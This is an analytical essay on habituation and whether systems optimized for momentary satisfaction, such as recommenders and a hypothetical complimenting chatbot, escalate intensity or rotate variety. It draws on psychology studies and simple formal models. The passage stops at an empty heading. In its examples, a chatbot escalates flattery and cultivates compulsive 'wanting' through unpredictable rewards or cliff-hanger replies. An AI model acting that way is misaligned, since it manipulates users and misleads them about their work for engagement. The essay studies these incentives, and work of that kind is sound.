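# Novelty-seeking and escalation in systems optimized for momentary satisfaction

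## What habituation is and how a system might respond to it

Habituation is a decline in the response to a stimulus caused by repeated exposure, rather than by fatigue or changes in the senses. Suppose a chatbot often opens its replies with a compliment. On Monday, "what a sharp question" pleases the user, who taps the heart under the reply. By Friday, the user has seen the same words forty times and no longer reacts to them, despite being no more tired than on Monday.

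Habituation matters to anyone who builds products on people's immediate reactions. Companies tune chatbots and recommender systems (the software that picks the next video or post a person sees) with an optimizer, which here means any process that changes what the system shows or writes to raise a measured score. Training runs and ranking algorithms are optimizers, and so are series of A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions to different users and keeps the one that does better. The score is often a momentary reward, such as a click, a rating or a heart, taken from the reaction to one item or reply. When a user's reaction to a repeated compliment fades, the score falls, and a stronger compliment might raise it again. If the reaction to the stronger compliment also fades and an even stronger one replaces it, the result is escalation, a continuing rise in the intensity of what the system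 supplies, driven by fading responses to earlier levels.

Escalation is only one possible outcome, and which outcome is likely depends a good deal on the details of habituation.

### How habituation works

In *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates*, Davis and Egger illustrate habituation with a cat and a bell. When the bell rings, the cat turns its head. After many rings, the turn becomes smaller and less frequent. Recordings from the first relay in the auditory pathway show the same electrical activity as before, so dulled hearing is not the reason. A different stimulus still draws a full turn of the head, which rules out tired muscles. If a mouse then runs past, the cat may turn its head again at the next ring. Psychologists call this revival of the old response by a new stimulus dishabituation.

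In 1966 Thompson and Spencer listed nine such features, which became the working definition of habituation. Rankin and colleagues revised the list in 2009 and added a tenth, that some of the effects last for hours, days or weeks. The response usually falls steeply at first and then levels off. It recovers, at least in part, when the stimulus is withheld for a while, but over repeated rounds of exposure and recovery it falls faster each time. Frequent presentation also speeds the decline. Dishabituation habituates too, so a mouse that runs past every few minutes soon stops restoring the response.

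Habituation also depends on intensity, the strength of a stimulus on one dimension. In Thompson and Spencer's list, weak stimuli lead to faster habituation, while very strong ones may lead to almost none. The usual explanation is the dual-process theory that Groves and Thompson proposed in 1970. On this theory, a novel or intense stimulus triggers both habituation, which weakens the response, and sensitization, which strengthens it. The observed response is the net result. A loud noise can keep producing a startle because sensitization masks the habituation.

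A 1968 experiment by Davis and Wagner complicates this account and is directly relevant to escalation. They exposed animals to tones of different intensities, then tested them all at one common intensity. Davis and Egger report that the animals previously exposed to strong tones showed the larger drop in startle on this test. Startle therefore held up better during exposure to strong tones but was weaker afterwards. Startle at a tone is very different from pleasure at a compliment, but if the same pattern held, a user accustomed to lavish praise would keep reacting to it and would react less to a plain "good point" than someone who had only received plain praise.

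The strength of a stimulus also seems to affect whether it revives a habituated response. Stahlman et al. (2011) let crabs habituate to a visual predator and then played them a noise. Ten seconds at 89 decibels produced no significant recovery of the withdrawal response, but fifty seconds at 95 decibels did. Since the second noise was longer and louder, the comparison doesn't show which change caused the recovery.

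### Rewards and praise

The stimuli discussed so far come before a response and trigger it. A compliment follows something the user did, so if it affects their behavior, it does so as a reward. Theories of learning have mostly treated a reward's power as constant. Lloyd, Medina and colleagues (2014), in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, argue that rewards also weaken through habituation, and that mild sensory and social rewards, such as a light coming on, smiles or praise, weaken much faster than food does for a hungry animal.

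In their own experiments, rats could poke their snouts into a hole to switch on a light for five seconds. The rats poked less as each session went on, but more again when the experimenters moved the light to the other end of the chamber or sounded a loud warbling tone. Rats that got the light at irregular times, on average once in six minutes, poked more than rats that got it for every poke, which was the result most at odds with ordinary reward theory. Lloyd and colleagues attribute this to slower habituation when the reward is rarer. However, the two schedules also differed in predictability, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

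To compare declines between animals that respond a lot and animals that respond a little, they compute a habituation rate:

HR = 100 × (responses in first period − responses in lowest period) ÷ (total responses × minutes between the two periods)

The formula isn't specific to rats. Suppose a group of users taps the heart 38, 26, 16, 8 and 12 times in five successive ten-minute stretches. The total is 100, and the count drops by 30 from the first stretch to the lowest, thirty minutes later. HR is therefore 1, meaning the response rate falls each minute by one percent of the session's total. A group that tapped ten times as often in the same proportions would have the same HR.

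There is human evidence too. In a study that Lloyd and colleagues describe, people clicked a square on a screen to earn food, pictures or statements such as "good job". Once clicking had fallen below a third of its initial rate, the experimenters changed the kind of reward, its amount, its schedule, or just the colour of the screen. Clicking rose in 89% of the people who experienced a change. That figure combines praise with food and pictures, so there is no separate estimate for praise. An older paper, *Person specificity of the "social deprivation-satiation effect"*, tested praise alone. An experimenter said "good" either 2 or 16 times to each of 40 third-graders during a ten-minute task, and then either the same adult or a stranger used the word as the reward in a second task. Hearing "good" more often made it a weaker reward later, but only when the same adult said it. The experiment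 leaves open whether a chatbot would count as the same person when its manner changes.

### Pleasure that fades and comes back

Pleasure is distinct from response, and research on it uses different terms. *Hedonic adaptation* (Frederick and Loewenstein, 1999) defines its title term as a reduction in the emotional intensity of good or bad circumstances, and covers examples including noise, imprisonment, food and increases in wealth. Hedonic adaptation can thus occur when a condition persists, such as a higher salary. *The Properties and Antecedents of Hedonic Decline* (Galak and Redden, 2018) reviews the narrower case in which repeated exposure reduces enjoyment, and groups the causes into feedback from the body, changes in perception, and people's reflections on their own consumption.

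One perceptual cause is a shift in what the psychologist Harry Helson called the adaptation level, the intensity a person has become used to, against which a new stimulus feels strong or weak. Someone used to effusive replies may find an ordinary polite one cold.

Satiation is the fall in enjoyment of one item as a person repeats it, and recovery is the return of enjoyment after a break. The length of break needed varies widely. Redden (2015), in *Desire over Time*, cites a study in which people ate the same macaroni and cheese once a week for five weeks and showed no satiation, so a seven-day break was enough. In another study, people heard the chorus of their favourite song twenty times and had barely recovered three weeks later. They enjoyed it fully again only if the experimenters first asked them to recall other musicians they had heard in the meantime. This suggests that satiation is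 partly a judgement a person makes on the spot ("I keep hearing this"), and that reminders of variety can reduce it.

People are poor judges of how they habituate. Redden reports that breaks in a massage slowed satiation, yet people choosing beforehand preferred a massage without breaks. A system that gave users what they asked for would, in this case, give them the version they tire of sooner.

Research on pleasure disagrees with research on reflexes about the effect of intensity, and is somewhat inconsistent itself. Redden lists greater stimulus strength among the factors that speed satiation, and notes that this conflicts with Thompson and Spencer. But one of his own examples seems to support Thompson and Spencer. Over five meals, people's liking for a lower-calorie spaghetti bolognese fell more than their liking for the regular version. He also thinks it likely that complex, intense experiences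 satiate more slowly. We therefore can't assume that a stronger compliment or a more dramatic video will keep its appeal longer than a milder one.

### How quickly ordinary media wear out

*Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) collects experiments on the kinds of content that recommender systems handle. All ratings below are on 100-point scales.

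| What people rated | Exposure | Fall in reported happiness |
|---|---|---|
| A song | From 10 seconds in to one minute in | 15 points |
| A painting | Three viewings of 15 seconds | About 12 points |
| A sticker they had chosen and put on an everyday object | Three days | 4.5 points |
| An image from a web search | Six viewings of 10 seconds | 1.75 to 7.75 points, depending on sentimental value |

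These effects are sizeable for such brief exposures. But Curmei and colleagues give no sample sizes, and all the exposures except the sticker are too short to show much about what happens over weeks of use. Repeatedly asking someone how much they are enjoying a song may also draw their attention to the repetition, which, according to Redden, speeds satiation.

People seem to enjoy repeating longer and richer experiences more than they expect to. O'Brien (2019) ran seven studies with 3,356 participants in total. In the first three, people went through a museum exhibit, a film or a video game once in full. Some then repeated it, while others predicted how a repeat would feel. The predictors underestimated how enjoyable it would be, even where enjoyment did fall.

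People also tire of pleasures in different ways. *Identifying the temporal profiles of hedonic decline* distinguishes among people whose enjoyment stays flat, declines steadily, or drops early. An average curve can therefore describe almost no one, and a system that personalizes its output would face different pressures with different users. In the experiments reported in *Investigating the dynamics of affect*, pleasant feelings declined linearly as pleasurable stimuli were repeated, and novel stimuli slowed the decline.

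Sometimes repetition instead makes people like a thing more, which is called the mere exposure effect. Curmei and colleagues describe an experiment that showed people pictures of invented products of varying proportions. Each additional exposure to a given shape raised its rating by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but the gain shrank to 0.03 when the presentation drew attention to the product's unfamiliarity. On a 100-point scale, 0.2 is roughly 3 points per exposure, which is not much smaller than the loss per viewing for the paintings. A meta-analysis of 200 studies supports the general effect, although much of the research uses stimuli that mean nothing to the viewer, such as Japanese characters shown to people who cannot read them.

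The two effects can both occur if familiarity increases liking most while a thing is still new. Redden describes people who ate an unfamiliar yogurt every day for a week, expecting to like it less, and came to like it more. A chatbot's manner is also unfamiliar to a new user, so its compliments could become more appealing for some time before they start to lose their appeal, and a short experiment might measure only the increase.

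Curmei and colleagues write mere exposure as a rule for updating taste. If π is a list of numbers describing what a user prefers at time t, and v describes the item shown, then

π(t+1) − π(t) = γ (v(t) − π(t))

where γ lies between 0 and 1. Each showing closes a fixed fraction of the gap between the user's taste and the item. In their simulations, a recommender that always picked the item with the highest predicted rating drew the user's taste to whatever it kept recommending. Under this rule an optimizer has no need of stronger material, since repetition does the job. The simulations show what the rule implies, and leave open how far real users follow it.

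### Liking and wanting

Most of the experiments on songs and paintings asked people how much they enjoyed something, whereas the rats' response to the light showed only how hard they would work for it. Neuroscientists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues showed that liking can persist without wanting. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, no longer sought food but still made the facial movements of pleasure when sugar touched their tongues.

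The separation can also run the other way in people, who may check a phone all evening with little enjoyment of what they find. Whether an optimizer tracks liking or wanting depends on how it is scored. A heart or a star rating is closer to a measure of liking, a return visit is closer to a measure of wanting, and a click could reflect either. So people can like something less without using it less. Research on stimulant drugs hints at how that might happen. Lloyd and colleagues found that nicotine and methamphetamine slowed the decline in rats' responding for the light, an effect they attribute to dopamine. Counting snout-pokes cannot show whether the rats also went on enjoying the light.

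### What an optimizer could do, and what would have to be shown

The obvious response to Friday's unnoticed compliment is to make the next one more intense, so that "what a sharp question" becomes "the most brilliant question anyone could ask". Responses to strong stimuli habituate slowly, at least in reflexes, which supports this approach, but Davis and Wagner's result is evidence against it in the longer run.

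The system can also use novelty, meaning a stimulus that differs in kind from recent ones, whatever its intensity. The chatbot could switch to praising the user's humour, or tell a story. Rotation is easier because it needs only a modest stock of openings, and the user's response to each recovers while the others are in use. Redden points out that variety in general has a drawback, which is that it means sometimes choosing a less preferred option, such as a second-favourite restaurant.

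Rest means leaving the compliment out until it can please again. *Hedonomics* recommends the same for television series, which give viewers more pleasure in spaced portions than in a two-day binge, and Kim (2023) argues that both firms and consumers can arrange episodes of consumption to limit the decline in pleasure. But if every reply is scored, leaving out the compliment lowers today's score, and the gain doesn't come until next week. The system could also give compliments at unpredictable times, like the light that the rats worked hardest for. Or it could let liking fade and increase wanting instead, for example with notifications or replies that break off just before the interesting part.

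A system can come to respond to habituation without anyone designing it to. If a company runs A/B tests and keeps whichever version gets more hearts, its product will drift toward whatever works best among the versions it tries. If it tries only stronger compliments, it will never find out that rotating between different compliments would have worked as well.

The worry about escalation therefore involves three claims, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that there is pressure to escalate, because more intensity scores better than variety or rest when users habituate and the system is scored on momentary satisfaction. This is partly a theoretical question, and the answer depends on how quickly people tire and recover.

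A further claim is that real systems respond to this pressure by escalating. Rising intensity alone doesn't establish this. People may simply prefer warmer replies or more extreme videos than the system used to supply, in which case intensity should rise once and then hold steady. Or users may look for stronger material themselves, and the system follows. To show escalation, researchers have to show that intensity keeps rising and that it rises because users' responses are fading.

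The remaining claim, that users come to harm, is independent of the other two. A series of increasingly loud action films may only bore its audience. Praise that misleads people about their work can hurt them even if the amount of praise stays the same, and even if they never tire of hearing it.

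## The case that rewarding momentary response leads to escalation

The best-known warning about escalation concerns YouTube. During the 2016 US presidential campaign, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci watched videos of Donald Trump's rallies to check some quotations, and the site began recommending white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. She opened a second account to watch videos of Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders, and the recommendations soon included left-wing conspiracy theories. The same happened outside politics, where videos about vegetarianism led to ones about veganism and videos about jogging led to ones about ultramarathons. Tufekci (2018), in *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer*, concluded that the recommendation algorithm appears to "constantly up the stakes".

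Tufekci points to Google's business model rather than a plot by engineers. Google sells its users' attention to advertisers and earns more the longer they watch. She guesses that the algorithm exploits a pattern in what people watch: they are drawn to material more extreme than what they started with, or to incendiary material in general. If people simply like incendiary videos, a recommender will find the most incendiary ones available and stay there, so intensity will rise only once. If people want something more extreme than whatever they watched last, there is no natural place to stop. Tufekci's analogy fits this second possibility. She compares YouTube to a restaurant that serves ever more sugary and fatty food. The diners' tastes adjust, they look for still more sugar and fat, and the restaurant supplies it.

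Tufekci's evidence is thin, and she says good data are scarce because Google is reluctant to share them. Morris (2018), in *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism*, called her exercise unscientific but noted that a Wall Street Journal investigation had reached similar conclusions. Tufekci also recorded only what the site offered her. She doesn't say whether she had lost interest in ordinary rally videos, and without that loss of interest the pattern isn't yet escalation.

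Eight months later Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, described a related incentive in *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement* (2018). He wrote that engagement rises on average as a post gets close to the limit of what Facebook's rules allow, even when people say afterwards that they didn't like the post. Photographs just short of nudity and offensive posts just short of hate speech both drew more engagement. He argued that a stricter limit wouldn't remove the incentive, because the same pattern would appear at the new limit. Facebook's remedy was to show a post to fewer people the closer it came to the limit, so that its maker would gain less from being provocative.

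If people react to posts that they say they dislike, a score based on reactions measures wanting rather than liking. But Zuckerberg was comparing posts, and he said nothing about reactions wearing off. A constant taste for provocative material would produce the same result. His note supports one premise of the argument for escalation, that stronger material gets more reactions up to a ceiling, but it does not show whether habituation plays a role. It also gives no figures for the size of the effect.

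### Preference amplification

A group of researchers from Facebook and Harvard worked out how a feedback loop could drive the process. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, model a recommender that estimates a user's tastes, gives every item a score on that basis, and mostly shows the items with the highest scores. From an item's score s it also predicts the probability that the user will like the item. The main assumption is that users drift. Someone who sees an item they already lean toward becomes a little more likely to like it than the system predicted, and someone who sees an item they lean away from becomes a little less likely. In symbols,

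true probability − predicted probability = γ · α · d(s)

where γ measures how impressionable the user is, α shrinks the drift as the prediction gets close to certainty, and d(s) is a curve that peaks at moderate scores, because people with firm opinions don't move much. Take an item with a score of 1 and a user with γ = 0.5. The system predicts a 73% chance that the user will like the item, and the true chance is about 85%. Feedback then pushes the estimate of the user's taste upward, and the user exceeds the new estimate too.

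Kalimeris and colleagues prove that under these assumptions the estimated tastes grow stronger at every step and never settle. In their simulations, the predicted probability of liking an item approached 1 for items the user leaned toward and 0 for all others. They also simulated a catalogue of 100,000 items, a small share of them problematic. A user with some initial interest in the problematic items saw more and more of them, even when they made up only 0.1% of the catalogue. Ordinary items that suited the user's initial taste led to the problematic ones, as rally videos might lead to conspiracy theories.

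This resembles escalation on the surface, but the cause is almost the opposite of habituation. Users in the model never tire of what they see. They become keener on it, and the recommender adapts. A feed full of extreme videos isn't enough to tell whether the viewer has grown bored with mild videos or fonder of extreme ones. Preference amplification therefore can't replace an argument from habituation, which needs a model in which responses fade.

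### A model with an adaptation level

The simplest such model builds on Helson's adaptation level. Let x be the intensity of an item, a the level the user has become used to, and r the user's response:

r = x − a

A compliment of intensity 6 pleases someone who is used to 4 and disappoints someone who is used to 8. After each exposure the adaptation level moves a fraction k of the way toward the intensity the user has just met:

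new a = a + k(x − a)

Some psychological evidence supports measuring the response from a moving reference point. *Subjective functions* (2025) cites a gambling experiment by Rutledge and colleagues in which people's momentary sense of well-being depended strongly on recent prediction errors, the gaps between what they got and what they expected. It also cites the well-known finding that lottery winners take less pleasure than other people in mundane events. However, what people expect isn't quite the same as what they are used to, and neither finding comes from a media product.

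Since x − a is just r, the second equation says that each exposure raises the adaptation level by k times the response. Turned around, the response to any exposure is the change in the adaptation level divided by k. When we add up the responses over a long series of exposures, all the intermediate values of a cancel, leaving

total response = (final a − initial a) ÷ k

The system is in effect rewarded only for raising the level of intensity the user is used to. If the user ends the month with the same adaptation level as at the start, the total reward for the month is zero, whatever sequence of replies the system used. A period of milder material doesn't help either, because the user responds negatively to it, and the extra pleasure when intensity returns only makes up for those negative responses.

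Suppose that intensity can't go above 10, k is 0.2, and the user's adaptation level starts at 0. The adaptation level only moves toward intensities the user has encountered, so it can't rise above 10 either. The total reward from any sequence is therefore at most 10 ÷ 0.2 = 50.

The system can collect those 50 points in many ways. It can raise intensity straight to 10 and stay there, which yields responses of 10, 8, 6.4, and so on. Or it can keep intensity exactly one unit above the adaptation level. Each exposure then yields a response of 1 and raises the adaptation level by 0.2, so intensity must also rise by 0.2 each time. It reaches the ceiling at the 46th exposure.

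| Exposure | Intensity after a jump | Response | Intensity on a gradual path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 6.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.34 | 2.8 | 1 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.14 | 4.8 | 1 |
| 46 | 10 | almost 0 | 10 | 1 |

By the 46th exposure, the jump has earned almost 50 and the gradual path 46. If the gradual path then stays at 10, it earns the remaining 4 as the user finishes adapting, so a perfectly patient optimizer would have no reason to prefer either path. The basic model therefore predicts that intensity ends up at the ceiling, but not that it climbs steadily.

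### Jumping and climbing

Two changes to the model break the tie, one in favor of the jump and the other in favor of the gradual path. The first is to make the system impatient, so that each exposure counts for less than the one before. If it counts for 10% less, the jump is worth about 36 and the gradual path about 10, because most of the gradual path's reward comes late. The extreme case of impatience is a recommender that always picks whatever gets the biggest immediate response. It goes straight to 10 and stays there while the response fades. An outside observer would see one large rise followed by a plateau, and might well think the rise reflects what people prefer.

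The other change is to add diminishing returns. A response of 10 may not be ten times as satisfying as a response of 1, and a user can tap the heart only once, however delighted they are. If satisfaction is the square root of r, the jump yields √10 + √8 + √6.4 and so on, or about 30 in total. The gradual path still yields 1 each time and reaches 46, so the optimizer now does best by raising intensity slowly, in many small steps.

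A slower climb spread evenly over a hundred exposures does better still. It yields about 69, compared with about 54 for a system that climbs for 46 exposures and then stays at the ceiling. So a system that plans for users who stay for years would have a reason to escalate so slowly that they might never notice.

When both changes apply, the outcome depends on how strong they are. With square-root satisfaction and the same 10% discount per exposure, the jump wins again, by 16 to 10. With a 2% discount, the gradual path wins by 30 to 26. These numbers don't come from measurements of real users, but they show that knowing a system is rewarded for momentary response isn't enough to predict whether intensity will jump or rise gradually.

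### When only proportions matter

People often notice changes in proportion to what is already there. One extra candle is obvious in a dark room and invisible in a bright one. If responses to media work like this, the natural version of the model is

r = ln(x/a)

where ln is the natural logarithm. To keep the response at 0.1, intensity has to stay about 10.5% above the adaptation level. With k still at 0.2, the adaptation level then rises by about 2.1% per exposure, and so does intensity. At that rate intensity doubles about every 33 exposures. For someone who gets ten compliments a day, that means a doubling every three or four days and a thousandfold increase in just over a month.

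It is hard to say what a compliment a thousand times as intense would be, so the logarithmic version is useful mainly for showing how difficult it is to maintain a constant response as the adaptation level moves. The system needs a larger addition each time, rather than the same small addition as in the linear version, and it reaches any ceiling sooner than the first few steps might suggest.

### Escalation without a model of habituation

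Most real recommenders don't work out how people adapt or plan around it. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, explains in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that social media algorithms rank posts chiefly by predicted engagement, which he defines as any score based only on a user's moment-to-moment actions. Companies use it because every post produces immediate feedback, whereas they have no good way to trace how one ranking decision affects whether someone is still using the product next year. He also says that the algorithms use very little psychological knowledge. They look for patterns in behaviour, roughly by checking how similar users reacted to similar posts.

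Such a system could still pick up some of the effects of habituation. Narayanan notes that the inputs to the prediction include the items a user has just interacted with. If people who have watched ten mild videos tend to click on a stronger one, the ranking can exploit that pattern without representing boredom.

The company's A/B tests can also lead to escalation, since they usually compare a changed version with the existing product. Suppose users are fully used to compliments of intensity 5, so that their response is 0, and the company tries intensity 6 on half of them. The responses in that half are 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on, adding up to about 4.5 over ten exposures, compared with 0 in the other half, so the company adopts the change. Within a few weeks everyone is used to 6 and the response is back to 0. In the next test, 7 beats 6 by the same margin. After five successful tests, intensity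 is at 10, and once users are used to that, their response is 0 again.

Reversing an increase is harder. A test of 9 against 10 shows a loss because users accustomed to 10 find 9 disappointing, even though in this model they would be just as content with 9 after a few weeks. Each winner becomes the new baseline that users are used to when the next test begins. The climb is gradual here because companies tend to test small changes.

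### Novelty effects in real tests

The story about tests relies on novelty effects, early reactions to a change that shrink as people get used to it. These effects are real and fairly common. Chen, Liu and Xu (2018), in *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments*, describe a method they built at LinkedIn that looks for a steady trend in an experiment's daily effect. It flagged many experiments, and in most cases the people running them hadn't expected a novelty effect. The most susceptible changes were big redesigns, notifications and badges, and recommendations drawn from a small pool of candidates, such as People You May Know. Users respond eagerly to notifications at first, for example, then learn to ignore them or switch them off. The method can mistake other trends for novelty effects, because an experiment launched at a weekend can show a similar trend when people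 behave differently on weekdays.

A declining effect can also have causes other than habituation. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) reports a test on the msn.com homepage in which Microsoft replaced a button for Outlook.com with one that opened its Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28% and clicks on the whole page by 4.7%, but the gap between the two versions shrank quickly from day to day. Sadeghi and colleagues think users were confused and clicked the button expecting the old page. Clicks on the neighbouring button also rose by 27%, perhaps because people were checking whether it had changed too. Microsoft stopped the test early to avoid annoying people. A click score would therefore have rewarded a change that users disliked, but the decline in clicks wasn't caused by a pleasure wearing off.

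How much such effects distort decisions depends on how long the tests run. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) says that A/B tests typically run for several days or weeks and can mislead companies that treat the results as permanent. In the example with compliments, the more intense version wins by an average of 0.45 per exposure if the test covers ten exposures, but by only 0.1 if it covers fifty. A longer test shrinks the advantage but doesn't reverse it, because nothing in the model makes the stronger compliment worse in the long run.

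*Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a review of industry practice, describes a similar pattern among people who run tests professionally. Most participants agreed that novelty effects are common and usually change the size of an effect but not its direction. They disagreed about whether this changes many decisions. One platform ignores the first few days of data. If k is 0.2 and users receive ten compliments in those days, nearly 90% of the response would already be gone, so this would be a strong safeguard. It would help much less if users adapted more slowly.

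Other distortions do change which version wins. The same review cites an earlier industry paper's finding that signals of content quality were associated with lower predicted engagement but could improve long-term retention. It also reports that when a social network changes its ranking, half of the eventual effect on daily active users can take about a month to appear. A two-week test of better material could therefore record the drop in engagement and miss most of the benefit, which is a reason to expect pressure toward sensational content whether or not users habituate to it.

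Some effects grow simply because people need time to learn a new feature, and their engagement increases as they do. Sadeghi and colleagues call this the primacy effect. Short tests undervalue such changes, so a company could reject a calmer style of reply that its users would have come to appreciate. It could equally reject a more effusive one, so the primacy effect does not consistently raise or lower intensity.

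### How much depends on the assumptions

The formula for total response is exact, given the assumptions. But several of them are doubtful, and some matter more than others.

The model assumes that people adapt completely, so any constant intensity eventually earns nothing. Suppose instead that the adaptation level reaches only 80% of the intensity a person meets. Then a steady intensity of 10 keeps earning 2 per exposure indefinitely, and a system that jumps to 10 collects 240 over the first hundred exposures, compared with a limit of 50 under complete adaptation. Because high intensity now has lasting value, the system would raise it once and have no need to keep raising it. The evidence on whether people adapt completely is mixed. Curmei and colleagues mention reviews that support adaptation to imprisonment and to higher income but find inconclusive evidence for noise.

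The incentive to escalate also depends on how fast people adapt. With k at 0.2, about half of the response to a new level is gone after three exposures. With k at 0.02, that takes about 34 exposures, and the most reward the system can earn rises from 50 to 500. Escalation therefore earns the system more from people who adapt slowly, but it is much less urgent.

The model also leaves out recovery that doesn't lower the system's score. The adaptation level falls only when the user meets milder material and responds negatively to it, and those negative responses reduce the total. Real users sleep, go on holiday and use other apps. If a user's adaptation level falls from 10 to 8 over a weekend away, the system can earn another 10 points on Monday without exceeding the old intensity. Companies' metrics can have a similar effect. Users can give a heart but not a negative one, so a plain reply may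 lower a chatbot's score very little while it lowers what the user is used to. When recovery has little effect on the score, a system has alternatives to escalation, including rest.

The model also leaves out variety, because it has only one dimension. A chatbot whose compliments no longer please the user can turn to jokes, for which the user's adaptation level may still be close to 0. With five such dimensions, each with a ceiling of 10 and no influence on the others, the total available would be 250, and the system could gain quite a lot before any of them became intense.

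Finally, the model assumes that people who have got used to one level of intensity always welcome more. A large field experiment by Kalimeris and colleagues counts against this. They identified Facebook users for whom more than a quarter of the videos seen in a week were borderline, meaning close to nudity but within the rules. They multiplied the ranking scores of borderline videos by 0.1 for 37,000 of these users and left the scores unchanged for a similar group. After three weeks, the users who saw less borderline material were interacting with content up to 2% more than the other group.

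That counts against the view that the strongest material always gets the most engagement. It can still be consistent with Zuckerberg's note, because he was describing the average reaction to one post, while the experiment measured everything that heavily exposed people did over three weeks. A single borderline video may get more attention than an ordinary one even if the fiftieth makes people less inclined to like or comment on anything. But the experiment included only users with unusually high exposure, so we can't infer from it what would happen to someone who sees such videos occasionally.

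A peak of this kind also appears in *Ads that Stick* (2025), a mathematical model of how often to show an advertisement. The benefit rises over the first few repetitions as people become familiar with the ad, then falls as adaptation and irritation outweigh familiarity. The model varies the number of repetitions rather than their intensity, and the peak comes from the assumed equations. Still, if compliments stop being pleasant above an intensity of 6, the useful ceiling in the adaptation model is 6 and the most reward a system can get is 30.

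How far intensity would rise depends on what the company counts. Narayanan gives the example of online ads with pictures of earwax and toenail fungus. If one viewer in a thousand clicks out of morbid curiosity, the ad counts as a success, and the score doesn't include the people who leave the page in disgust. A system rewarded for clicks could keep raising intensity well after most people have stopped enjoying it.

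### Preferences that grow without limit

Curmei and colleagues raise a more general objection to some of the theoretical work. A 2019 model by Ray Jiang and colleagues, in which repeated recommendation strengthens a user's interest in an item, predicts that interest will grow without bound. Curmei and colleagues consider this implausible and take it as a sign that the equations for the user are wrong. The same objection applies to the logarithmic version of the adaptation model, which predicts a thousandfold increase in a month. It doesn't apply to the version with a ceiling, but that version makes a weaker prediction, since the climb stops at 10, where no further reward is available.

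Their objection to preference amplification is different. Kalimeris and colleagues define the user's true taste as the system's estimate plus some drift, so a change in the estimate directly changes that taste, even if the user hasn't seen anything new. Curmei and colleagues suspect that this gets cause and effect wrong, and it does seem to build the runaway result into the starting assumptions. The result is also less dramatic than it sounds, because a score that grows forever only means that the predicted chance of a like approaches 100%, and the difference between 99% and 99.99% would hardly be visible in anyone's feed.

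Curmei and colleagues also built their own models and ran simulations. They proved that preferences in these models always stay within bounds set by the user's initial tastes and the available items. In their model of hedonic adaptation, tastes drift back toward a fixed baseline whatever the recommender does, so there is little for it to exploit.

In another of their models, which is closer to the idea of an adaptation level, users compare each item with a weighted average of their recent ratings. Their taste moves toward items that are better than this average and away from items that are worse. The researchers paired these users with a recommender that always picked the item with the highest predicted rating. At first the user was pleasantly surprised and grew fonder of the item, so the recommender showed it again. The user's expectations then rose to match, and a slightly disappointing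 experience was enough to start a decline. Because expectations fell more slowly than enjoyment, each further showing disappointed the user again. The user ended up with almost no interest in anything, until they happened to enjoy some other kind of item and the cycle started again.

In the model, a recommender that favoured high ratings produced booms and collapses rather than a steady climb. The swings were larger and more frequent when the recommender favoured high ratings more strongly. Curmei and colleagues caution that they know of no psychological research that has found such cycles, and they didn't test the model on data from real users.

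One of their simulations is more favourable to the case for escalation. Users' tastes followed the mere exposure rule, and the recommender showed only items in the direction the user's taste had most recently moved. It achieved higher ratings and more diverse recommendations than the standard method, which provably gives the best trade-off between the two when tastes are fixed. Pushing users further in a direction they had already started moving therefore improved ratings, but these simulated users never got tired of anything, and their tastes moved in circles rather than toward an extreme.

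In both the adaptation-level model and the surprise model, people judge experience against a moving standard, but the first leads to escalation and the second to boredom because disappointment affects people differently. In the adaptation-level model, someone who no longer reacts to "what a sharp question" will still react to a bigger compliment. In the surprise model, the disappointment puts them off compliments, so a bigger one doesn't interest them either. Their interest returns only after a while, and for something else.

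## The case that habituation favours variety and rest over intensity

If users' response to something recovers after a break, a system that has other things to show them loses little by waiting. A chatbot that rotates among four equally pleasing compliments may earn more hearts than one that repeats a single, very lavish compliment in every reply. On this view, habituation pushes an optimizer toward a larger repertoire, and a system escalates when it has no alternatives or has never tried them.

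### Rebounding bandits

*Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues, 2021) models this idea mathematically. It builds on the multi-armed bandit, a standard machine learning problem in which a system repeatedly chooses one of several options and collects a reward each time. Each option's average reward is fixed in the ordinary version, but in a rebounding bandit the reward falls the more the system uses that option and recovers while the system uses something else.

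Each item has a base reward b, which is what it earns from a user who hasn't met it before. It also has a satiation level s, which starts at zero. Each showing adds 1 to s, and from one step to the next s shrinks to a fraction g of its value:

new s = g(s + 1) if the system has just shown the item

new s = g · s if the system has just shown something else

The reward for showing the item is then

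reward = b − L · s

where L measures how strongly satiation spoils enjoyment. (Liu and colleagues write γ and λ for g and L, let them differ between items, and add random noise to the satiation.)

Suppose b = 10, L = 4 and g = 0.5, and the chatbot uses the same compliment in every reply. The first use earns 10. Satiation is then 0.5, so the second earns 8, and the next two earn 7 and 6.5. Satiation approaches g ÷ (1 − g) = 1, the value at which the new s equals the old one, so the amount each use earns approaches 6.

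If the chatbot instead rotates among n compliments, satiation with each one fades for n steps before the chatbot repeats it, and the level just before each repeat settles at gⁿ ÷ (1 − gⁿ). Alternating between two compliments is enough to recover most of the loss.

| What the chatbot shows | Satiation at each showing | Long-run reward per showing |
|---|---|---|
| One compliment, b = 10 | 1 | 6 |
| One stronger compliment, b = 12 | 1 | 8 |
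| Two compliments in rotation, b = 10 | 0.33 | 8.67 |
| Four compliments in rotation, b = 10 | 0.07 | 9.73 |

Making the compliment 20% stronger therefore yields less reward than adding a second compliment that is no better than the first. Each showing lowers the reward from every later showing of the same item. With these numbers, the loss is 2 points when the showings are one step apart, 1 point at two steps and half a point at three, so a good schedule keeps showings of the same item as far apart as it can.

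### When a short-sighted system rotates by itself

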